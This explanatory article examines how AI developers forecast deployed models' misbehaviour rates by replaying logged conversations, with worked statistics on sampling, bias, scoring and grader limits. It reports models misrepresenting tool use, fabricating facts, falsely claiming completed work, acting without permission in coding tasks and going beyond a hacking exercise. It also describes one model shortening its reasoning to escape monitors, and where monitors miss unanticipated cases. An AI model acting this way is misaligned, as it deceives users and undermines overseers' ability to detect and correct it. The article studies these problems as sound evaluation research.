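Williams and colleagues chose long sampling windows to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal changes. The drawback is that some of the material was old. When they began measuring GPT-5.4's real behaviour on 12 March, their newest GPT-5.2 conversation was 40 days old and their oldest was three months old.

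They later compared how much misbehaviour rates varied from week to week under one model with how much the rates changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, but for the largest swings, the change of model mattered more.

If the rate changes while the model stays the same, a likely reason is that users have started asking for different things, perhaps because a school term has begun. Recent prefixes would then give a better forecast than older ones, and OpenAI now suggests using the most recent data available.

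The evidence for this is weaker because OpenAI also updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments. If a new system prompt caused the change, newer conversations won't help unless the replay also uses the new prompt.

Chance could account for some of the variation too. If the weekly figures come from the samples in the table, an average week of GPT-5 data has about 14,000 conversations. A misbehaviour with a steady rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would appear once or twice in such a week, and could easily appear once one week and three times the next. Williams and colleagues excluded weeks with unusually little data, but that doesn't remove this noise. They also left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment.

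Recent data still seems the sensible default for a company with as much traffic as OpenAI. A smaller developer has a harder choice, because last week's conversations may be too few to include anything rare.

### How many prefixes a rare failure requires

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of replies, the chance that n random prefixes all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that chance must fall to 5%, which gives

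n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A test needs about 300,000 prefixes to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the same rule to a sample of 100,000 replies, which has a 95% chance of catching a failure with a rate of about 0.003%. If none of those replies contains the failure, its true rate could still be as high as 0.003%.

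At OpenAI's stated limit of 1 in 200,000 messages, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Three of OpenAI's four samples were this size.

Measuring how often a failure happens takes more data than spotting it once. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), a reliable estimate of a 1-in-100,000 event may need about a million samples. That many samples would contain ten cases on average, typically give or take about three (the square root of ten). Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 100 cases, which means ten million samples.

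### The threshold for unknown failures

An unknown failure is harder to rule out, because somebody has to recognise it as well as sample it. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above a rate of about 0.003%. They calculated this threshold from four numbers:

- The sample contained about 700,000 replies.
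- They assumed that their audit would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times.
- They allowed for at most 10 new types.
- They accepted a 5% chance of missing any type at or above the threshold.

Spreading the 5% over ten types leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is therefore the lowest rate at which a type has no more than a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times:

P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 replies) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005.

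For rare events, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of cases, λ = 700,000 × θ. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, turns the condition into

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005,

which gives λ ≈ 20. A type needs an expected count of 20 to be almost certain of appearing at least 10 times, so

θ = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000.

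A new misbehaviour just below this rate could still occur about 2,800 times a day on a service that produces 100 million daily replies. This rate is also based on the large sample that OpenAI collected after release. With 200,000 prefixes, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, the same calculation gives a threshold of 20 / 200,000 = 0.01%.

The calculation's weakest assumption is perfect recall, meaning the audit never misses a type with ten or more cases. If the audit needed 20 cases to detect a pattern, the expected count would have to be about 33 and the threshold would rise to 0.0048%. If it couldn't detect the behaviour at all, a larger sample wouldn't help.

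Williams and colleagues support the assumption with one success. Their audit of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They call this evidence limited because it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

### Prefixes chosen because a model failed there

Replaying only conversations that have already gone wrong makes the model in the recordings look worse than a new model, even when both are equally good. Testers may still want to do this because failures are so rare.

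Suppose a tester has 100,000 logged replies from an old model and wants to compare that model with a new one. Both models have a true failure rate of 0.4%, but they fail on partly different prefixes. The tester keeps the 400 prefixes on which the old model failed, then runs both models on them.

| Type of prefix | Number | Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate | Chosen prefixes | Old model fails again | New model fails |
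|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Hard for old model | 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Hard for new model | 1,000 | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 97,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 400 | 80 | 40 |

The old model failed on all 400 chosen prefixes in the log, and the new model fails on 40 of them, or 10%. Most of this apparent tenfold improvement is regression to the mean, because the tester chose occasions on which the old model was unlucky. When the tester reruns the old model on the same prefixes, its failure rate falls from 100% to 20%.

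The old model still looks twice as bad as the new one, because the chosen conversations include the old model's weak spots and none of the new model's. Running the old model again corrects for luck, but correcting for this second bias requires an unselected sample.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test set may overstate improvement because it consists of real prompts on which an earlier model misbehaved. On its prompts about non-violent crime, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 gave none. In real use, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. Selection might not fully explain the difference, since developers also try to fix known failures.

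In TraceDance, Min and colleagues also select on failure, keeping only points where the recorded model misbehaved. The average pass rate of 26.7% across nine leading models therefore doesn't show how often they fail at ordinary decisions. Most of the logs came from ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 models, so the prefixes may be especially hard for their successor, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro. It passed 23.5%, against 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, but three other companies' models did slightly worse than Doubao, so the results don't clearly show such an effect.

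A tester can also select conversations by a milder sign than failure, such as the user's mood worsening. OpenAI has used models to find such conversations, and they were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rulebook. Selecting them makes the search more efficient, but the violation rate in the sample would be about twice the real one. The search would also miss failures that users don't notice. This would have happened if the programmer had never opened the file with the special line for invoice 1047.

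The simplest precaution is to keep general samples separate from samples selected for a particular feature. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-term conversations with AI, has 1,227 messages drawn regardless of whether a good answer requires memory and 373 selected because it does. Its rates for ordinary traffic come only from the first group, because a pooled rate would describe neither group.

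Williams and colleagues suggest a way to combine them in future, which is to oversample risky conversations and then correct for it. Suppose a filter flags 1% of conversations as risky, and the tester draws 50,000 prefixes from the flagged conversations and 50,000 from the rest. If the candidate fails 50 times in the first group and once in the second, the estimated overall rate is

0.01 × (50 / 50,000) + 0.99 × (1 / 50,000) ≈ 0.003%.

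About two-thirds of that estimate comes from the single failure in the unflagged group. Without it, the estimate would have been 0.001%.

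## Generating the next response and forecasting misbehaviour rates

To forecast how often a candidate model will misbehave in deployment, testers have it answer each prefix in a sample, and a grader counts the bad answers. OpenAI published this method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026 and compared its forecasts with how the released models behaved.

### From a prefix to a forecast

The candidate model, X, writes the next reply to prefixes drawn at random from the recent traffic of the recorded model, Y. Williams and colleagues label these replies X → Y, so 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations.

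X should answer with the same software and tools it will have in the real product, or the closest available copy. The test replays only one step because continuing for more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misaligned behaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any of interest. Each category gets its own grader prompt, which the researchers freeze before measuring anything. Otherwise, making a prompt stricter or more lenient after release could make a good forecast look wrong or a bad one look accurate.

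For a category c, the forecast r_c(X → Y) is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. The outcome r_c(X) is the share of X's real replies that the same grader flags after release. Suppose the grader flags 50 of 200,000 simulated replies as hateful, and later flags 273 of 700,000 real ones:

r_hate(X → Y) = 50 / 200,000 = 25 per 100,000

r_hate(X) = 273 / 700,000 = 39 per 100,000

The counts are invented, but the rates are close to OpenAI's forecast and result for GPT-5.4.

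The developer can use the forecast when deciding whether to release the model. After release, the researchers repeat the audit and the grading on real traffic. They check whether the audit missed a type of misbehaviour, whether each known type became more or less common as predicted, and how close the forecast rates were to the observed rates.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is the symmetric multiplicative error, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. For hate, the exact rates were 25.1 and 39.0 per 100,000, so the error was 39.0 / 25.1 = 1.55×. A forecast 1.55 times too high would get the same score. Williams and colleagues prefer a ratio because they care most about mistakes that greatly change the expected harm.

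A ratio breaks down when one of the counts is zero. The researchers therefore use Jeffreys smoothing, which turns K cases in N replies into a rate of

(K + ½) / (N + 1).

With no cases in 200,000 replies, this gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. With 50 cases it gives 25.2 instead of 25.0, so it hardly changes the rates for common behaviours.

For their formal tests, the researchers use a binomial score, the negative log-likelihood. It measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct:

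score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast and K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. Lower is better. The result is a tiny number, so it is easier to read as a total for 100,000 replies. For hate, that total is

−[39 ln(0.000251) + 99,961 ln(0.999749)] ≈ 348.4.

GPT-5.2's real rate was 17.9. Using that as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives 354.4, so the simulation wins by 6.0.

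The binomial score gives common behaviours far more weight than the ratio does. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were 3.5 times too low for extremism and 2.5 times too low for fabricated facts. But fabricated facts are about 70 times as common, so the binomial score penalises the error on them about 40 times as heavily.

### How close the forecasts came

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from the four deployments to make and check forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover prohibited content and sensitive conversations, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine cover behaviours such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished a task. These nine also include cases where the model states in its reasoning that it is being tested.

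Across the resulting 60 forecasts, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×. For a behaviour that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of this size would give a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large. On a logarithmic scale, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

That correlation is weak evidence of accurate forecasting. The real rates for GPT-5.4 range from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, so any forecast that treats extremism as rare and fabricated facts as common will correlate well. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

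Predicting the direction of a change is a better test, because reusing the old rates always predicts no change. Williams and colleagues compared simulated replies from the old and new models to predict whether each behaviour would become more or less common. They made the same predictions from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test set, which covers nine categories and so gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

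| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

OpenAI emphasises the first row. Its simulation missed only one large change. Both methods predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less prohibited sexual content than GPT-5.1, but it produced more. But three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation predicted nine of the ten large changes correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted seven.

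The simulation's three correct predictions for extremism are also weak evidence, because each depends on a difference of roughly one case in samples of about 200,000 replies. Its rates went from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 for the first release, from 1.9 to 1.3 for the second, and from 0.8 to 1.3 for the third.

For small changes, neither method predicted the direction much better than a coin toss. That may not matter much to a developer, who can tolerate being wrong about whether a rate will rise or fall by a tenth. The larger problem is that nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so a developer can't tell which row of the table applies. The accuracy of large *predicted* changes is more useful to know. In the published figures, the simulated rates differed by at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of those 12.

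### Against the assumption that nothing changes

The researchers registered their hypotheses for GPT-5.4 in advance. The first was that the simulation would forecast misbehaviour rates better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The results did not support this hypothesis. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average.

The researchers tested the difference by assuming that neither method was better, in which case each category's difference in score could just as easily have favoured the other method. They tried every combination of plus and minus signs for these differences and counted how often the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did. This happened in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so there is no sign that the simulation has an advantage.

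A few common behaviours decided the result. In the last column below, a negative number means that the simulation beat the no-change assumption.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Difference in score per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
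| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| All 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

The method performed best on lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A developer relying on the old rate would have had no warning of the increase. The method did poorly on fabricated facts, where it forecast that the rate would halve, but the rate rose by a fifth. Leaving out that category would change the total from +64.6 to −35.0, which favours the simulation.

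By the simpler ratio, the simulated rate was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a constant bias in their pipeline, which matters most when the real rate has not changed. The bias also makes it risky to compare a simulated rate directly with an old real one. Of the eight GPT-5.4 forecasts that differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5×, only five were in the right direction.

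### Three versions of the GPT-5.4 forecast

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would also forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts. Those prompts are deliberately difficult, so the researchers first had to convert failure rates on them into expected rates in real use. For each category, they fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the two rates for the three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in real use.

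A line fitted to three points gives unreliable forecasts. GPT-5.4 showed no misbehaviour on the prompts about non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. Challenging Prompts was never meant to estimate such rates, so outperforming it here is a fairly modest achievement.

How convincing the win looks also depends on which version of the forecast one uses.

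| Version | When the researchers produced it | p, against no change | p, against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | 20 April, after release but before they saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | After they saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers made their simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, 21 April, so they made these forecasts without knowing the results. However, the forecasts were too late to inform the release.

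After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had made their method look better. They had made an error in the calculation for Challenging Prompts, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting both turned the method's apparent advantage over the no-change assumption into a slight disadvantage and left p = 0.047 for the comparison with Challenging Prompts. That p-value is the share of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sign combinations across nine categories, 24 in all, that favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did.

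Williams and colleagues say this last result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions. But only the forecasts they made before release could have affected the release, and those did not significantly beat either alternative.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model does arithmetic in its browser tool and behaves as though it had searched for something. For example, it might do this when a user asks for 17% of a price. The answer may well be right, but the model misrepresents how it got there. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the score was meant to reward.

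The researchers found in retrospect that their audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. The older conversations did not need to contain the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced it when answering them. Reading the old logs could not have revealed it. But this was an easy case, since calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

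The same behaviour then caused the study's most serious forecasting failure. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0 per 100,000, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, a sixfold fall. GPT-5.4's real rate was 35.2, a threefold rise and 21 times the forecast. Chance in sampling can't explain the gap, because a sample of 200,000 replies should contain about 70 cases at a rate of 35.2 and about three at a rate of 1.7.

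This also weakens the case for the audit. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the audit sample would have contained about three examples, far fewer than the ten at which the researchers assumed a new type of misbehaviour would be detected. If the simulation suppresses a behaviour, even a large sample can contain too few examples to detect it.

### Separating the two causes of error

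A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from both its own real conversations and those of GPT-5.2.

- Environment fidelity error is the difference between 5.4 → 5.4 and GPT-5.4's real rate. The model and the source of the conversations are the same, so apart from chance only the environment differs.
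- Prefix error is the difference between 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4. The model and the environment are the same, so apart from chance only the conversations differ.

The two errors multiply:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

A forecast can look good because two errors partly cancel. Suppose a behaviour really occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies, but the test environment halves that to 10. If the older conversations provoke the behaviour more often and raise the simulated rate to 15, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.33, compared with a factor of 2 from the environment alone.

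For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search or a file may no longer return what it did during the original conversation. Calculator hacking takes place inside a tool, which may be why the simulation reproduced it so poorly.

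OpenAI considers this good news, since engineers can improve a test environment but can't control what users will ask. That seems right for small updates. But the analysis covers only one release, and GPT-5.4 was similar enough to its predecessor that people probably used the two in similar ways. Users could ask a model with a major new tool for things that don't appear in the old logs. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such a change.

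A developer can do half of this check before release by running the old model on its own conversations as a control. If the simulation can't reproduce a known rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.2, its forecast for GPT-5.4 deserves little trust.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used GPT-5.4's conversations to estimate, for instance, that 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the company's harassment policy. These estimates are for the model alone, and OpenAI expected lower rates in the product because other safeguards also block bad replies. OpenAI called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases.

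OpenAI's next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), should have included a check of those forecasts, but the company says it had changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to make such comparisons a priority in future. Changing a new method between releases is understandable, but without a comparison, readers can't tell whether the GPT-5.5 forecasts were accurate.

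OpenAI did replay GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median environment error was 1.2× for prohibited content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. It also worked out how much of the error could be due to chance. If the simulation finds k₁ cases and real traffic contains k₂, chance alone should keep the ratio of the two rates below

exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

about 90% of the time, whichever rate is larger. With 10 cases in each sample the limit is 2.1×, and with 100 in each it is 1.26×. Most of the errors for prohibited content were small enough to be chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

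To forecast changes in misbehaviour rates, OpenAI compared simulated replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, with simulated replies from GPT-5.5. If the test environment halves the measured rate for both models, a real doubling from 10 to 20 still appears as a doubling, from 5 to 10. The comparison becomes inaccurate if the environment changes one model's rate by a larger factor than the other's.

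The forecast was for 40% more prohibited sexual content, about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two would still count as significant. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulated replies. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, that is reassuring only if the improved simulation can reproduce the behaviour in a model known to have it.

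For coding agents, OpenAI's simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more misaligned actions of severity 3 than GPT-5.5 when employees used it in Codex, and monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. Severity 3, on a scale that ends at 4, covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission.

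OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar forecast for Codex. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 54,218 employee tasks, with another model simulating the tools. Its monitor flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's at severity 3 or above, a fall of 53%. GPT-6 Sol, a later model, received 42 such flags on 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats these numbers as evidence about risks inside the company and warns that outside customers may use its models differently.

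The news outlet Transformer questioned OpenAI's conclusion about Astra, contrasting the company's description of it as the world's "most aligned model" with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In simulations of difficult hacking exercises, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. It still did so in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so its behaviour in a real one could differ.

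Both results can be true. Employees' ordinary coding tasks seldom resemble a hacking exercise that the model keeps failing, so a random sample of them provides little evidence of how Astra behaves in one. The 53% fall is a good reason to expect fewer bad actions in everyday coding, but it is weak evidence that a model is aligned in general.

### What the graders can see

The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so the two can agree even if the grader is wrong. Suppose 100 in 100,000 replies contain a lie, and the grader misses half of them in both the forecast and the measurement. Both rates would be 50 in 100,000, so the error would be 1×, which counts as perfect, even though the true rate is twice as high. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they note that the measurements may still be imperfect.

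False alarms matter most for rare behaviours. If 10 in 100,000 replies are harmful and the grader catches all of them, it needs to misjudge only one in 10,000 of the harmless replies to double the measured rate. OpenAI reports that its labels can be imprecise for rare behaviours and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise than others. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms in this category, possibly more for one model than for another. If the effect is unequal, it doesn't cancel out when OpenAI compares the two models.

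Graders of misaligned behaviour also depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI defines a fabricated fact as a statement that the model presents as true even though its reasoning indicates otherwise. A grader that saw only the final reply often could not tell a lie from an honest mistake. If a new model stops writing down its doubts, its measured rate of fabrication will fall even if it deceives people just as often.

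In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. When told that a monitor would read its reasoning, the model sometimes shortened it and occasionally escaped detection by monitors that saw only the reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor no longer recognises.

Less candid reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation for the 53% fall. OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually recognisable without the reasoning, and many severity-3 cases involve visible actions, such as using a password without permission. The evidence that milder deception fell is weaker. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, with decreases in deception and concealed uncertainty, which are much harder to judge without candid reasoning. Flags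 for searching for credentials, which leaves a trace in the commands a model runs, became more common. But flags for moving data to places it shouldn't go also fell, and those actions are visible too, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the decrease is due to less candid reasoning.

Misbehaviour that nobody has described to the monitor is harder still to catch. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested its coding monitor on 21 real transcripts it had labelled severity 3, classifying each ten times. The monitor rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the description of each transcript's type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a type nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. At the time, OpenAI's staff mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of these. OpenAI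 was developing an extra stage to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

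## What the user would have said next

OpenAI's forecasts grade a single reply, so they don't require predicting how the user would have reacted to it. Any longer replay does require this, because the log contains only the user's reaction to the recorded model's reply, not to the candidate's.

What the user would have said next is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Testers can avoid needing it or try to estimate it, but estimating it is much harder than it looks.

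### How soon recorded messages stop fitting

Suppose that after each new reply, the recorded next message still makes sense with probability 0.8. In a ten-turn replay, all ten messages fit with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

This assumes that the probability is the same in every conversation. If it is 0.99 in half of them and 0.61 in the other half, the average is still 0.8, but about 46% of ten-turn replays survive, nearly all of them from the first half. A tester who discards the broken replays would be left mostly with conversations in which people asked a series of separate questions, and with very few in which someone worked on one problem for an hour.

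Real chats vary in this way. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, read 50 real chats and found three common patterns. Some people paste in a text and ask questions about it, some ask loosely related questions, and some give repeated feedback on one piece of work, such as faulty code. Recorded messages should still fit the conversation well in the first two patterns, but badly in the third. The researchers also had a language model classify user messages, and it judged 36.4% of them to be self-contained, meaning a model could answer them without seeing anything earlier.

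A self-contained message won't confuse the candidate, but the user might never have sent it. A programmer who asks for a sales tax column at turn 32 presumably thinks invoice 1047 is fixed. If the candidate had said it couldn't find the error, the programmer would probably have stayed on the invoice. The figure can also be too pessimistic, because "yes, the second option" still makes sense if the candidate happened to offer the same second option.

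### Stopping, carrying on, or inventing a user

The simplest answer is to stop after one reply, so that every user message in the prefix is real and in its proper place. This assumes that the misbehaviour shows up in that reply, which is reasonable for an invented fact but less reasonable for a model that refuses a request twice and gives in the third time. A one-step replay can catch that only if the log already contains two requests and two refusals.

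A tester can also send the recorded messages regardless of how the model replies. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on tasks that suit it. The researchers started from conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece, then resent the same messages while changing the model's earlier replies. If the third message gives a price needed for a maths problem, the price is the same whatever the model said after the second. This let them measure how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer, but they note that their results leave out any effect of users adapting. With real users and open-ended work, the same method soon produces conversations like the one in which the programmer demands the removal of a line that isn't there.

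Third, a model can play the user. It receives the real prefix and the candidate's reply, and writes what the user might type next. Thirty real messages give it a good idea of how the programmer writes and how patient they are. The tester can also give it the rest of the log to show what the programmer wanted later, but then the simulated programmer may complain about a problem the real one hadn't noticed yet.

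Simulated users can respond to what the candidate actually did, which matters when the aim is to find failures. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed conversations from existing benchmarks with a model trained by trial and error to provoke a particular failure, such as the candidate admitting to a mistake it hadn't made. The fixed conversations found few failures or none. The trained model succeeded in 45%, 19% and 77% of its attempts on three tasks. But it was rewarded for causing failures, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary users would cause them.

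Estimating a rate requires a simulated user who behaves like real users, and it is hard to show that one does. Huang, Choshen and colleagues criticise earlier studies in which the simulated user only revealed one instruction piece by piece, because real people change the subject and ask unrelated questions.

The tester can easily check a simulated user by showing it the recorded model's own replies, for which the real users' reactions are known. Baumann and colleagues found that coding users push back in about half of all turns, so a simulated coding user that objects in only a tenth of them is clearly too agreeable. Passing this check is less informative than failing it, because a pass only shows that the simulation works for the kinds of replies the recorded model wrote, and the tester is most interested in replies that model never wrote.

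### Keeping only the cases where both models agree

Developers of recommendation systems face a simpler version of this problem, and they found a way to use only real reactions. In 2009, Yahoo's front page highlighted one news article for each visitor, chosen from a pool of about 20. The log recorded whether the visitor clicked on that article, but not whether they would have clicked on any of the others.

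Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested new article-selection software on records of past visits to Yahoo. For a share of visitors, Yahoo had picked the article at random. The researchers went through these visits one by one and ran the new software on each to see which article it would have shown. If it chose the article Yahoo had shown, they kept the visit and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise they ignored the visit.

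With K articles, a random choice matches the new software's choice once in K visits, whoever the visitor is, so the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits. Their average click rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate the new software would have achieved. With 20 articles, roughly two million of about 40 million logged visits remain. The researchers also ran one selection rule live during the same ten days, and its real click rate was very close to the estimate each day.

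The method has a weakness even for news. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that an article lasts between a few hours and two days and attracts fewer clicks as it ages. Software that learns as it runs receives data from only one visit in 20 during the test, so it has far less time to learn about each article than it would in real use.

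The method fails more completely on conversations. Yahoo could skip a mismatch because the next visit was usually from somebody else. In a conversation, the next message comes from the same person and depends on the reply that didn't match, so one mismatch ends the replay. If each turn had only 20 possible replies and the recorded model had picked among them at random, about one ten-turn conversation in 10 trillion would match throughout. Real matches would be even rarer, because replies run to hundreds of words and a model seldom writes the same one twice.

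A tester could relax the rule to accept replies that make the same decision in different words, but this can still bias the test because language models, unlike Yahoo's random selection, don't choose between decisions with equal probability. Suppose 90 of 100 requests are easy and both models answer them the same way. On the other ten, the recorded model guesses what the user meant, while the candidate asks. Keeping only the matches discards those ten, so the tester learns nothing about how people react to being asked, even though asking is the main difference between the two models.

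### Giving some conversations more weight

A tester can weight each conversation by how likely the candidate would have been to produce it, instead of discarding some. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) used this approach for advertisements on the search engine Bing and explained when it is needed.

Rerunning old data is enough if the tester knows every step between the change and the measurement. For example, a developer can run a new image classifier on old pictures and count its mistakes, because the pictures don't change in response to the classifier. For Bing, one of the steps was a person deciding whether to click, and the researchers didn't know how people made that decision.

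Reweighting gets around the undocumented user. For a conversation with T replies, the weight is

w = [new(1) / old(1)] × [new(2) / old(2)] × … × [new(T) / old(T)],

where new(t) is the probability that the candidate would have written the logged reply t after the conversation so far, and old(t) is the same probability for the recorded model. The average of w × y over all the logs estimates the outcome under the candidate, where y is, for example, 1 if the user gave up and 0 if not.

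The user's response doesn't appear in the formula because its probability is the same on the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels out. This assumes that people who see the same conversation respond in the same way whichever model wrote it, and don't react to, say, the new model's name or speed.

Reweighting worked well at Bing. Researchers randomly raised or lowered the threshold that an advertisement has to pass to appear prominently, and collected 22 million search pages in five weeks. They reweighted those pages to estimate the clicks and revenue that a threshold about 18% lower would bring, and the estimates closely matched live traffic that used the lower threshold. But they treated every search page as a separate trial. Their estimates assume that users and advertisers don't change their habits in response, as the researchers state in the question they set out to answer.

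In conversations the weights multiply, and this quickly uses up the data. Suppose that the ratio for each reply is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance. The average ratio is 1, so the estimate is right on average. The average squared ratio is

(0.5² + 1.5²) / 2 = 1.25.

After T replies, the average squared weight is 1.25^T, so n logs are about as informative as n / 1.25^T conversations with the candidate itself (the effective sample size).

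| Replies | Average squared weight | Effective sample size of 100,000 logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 32,768 |
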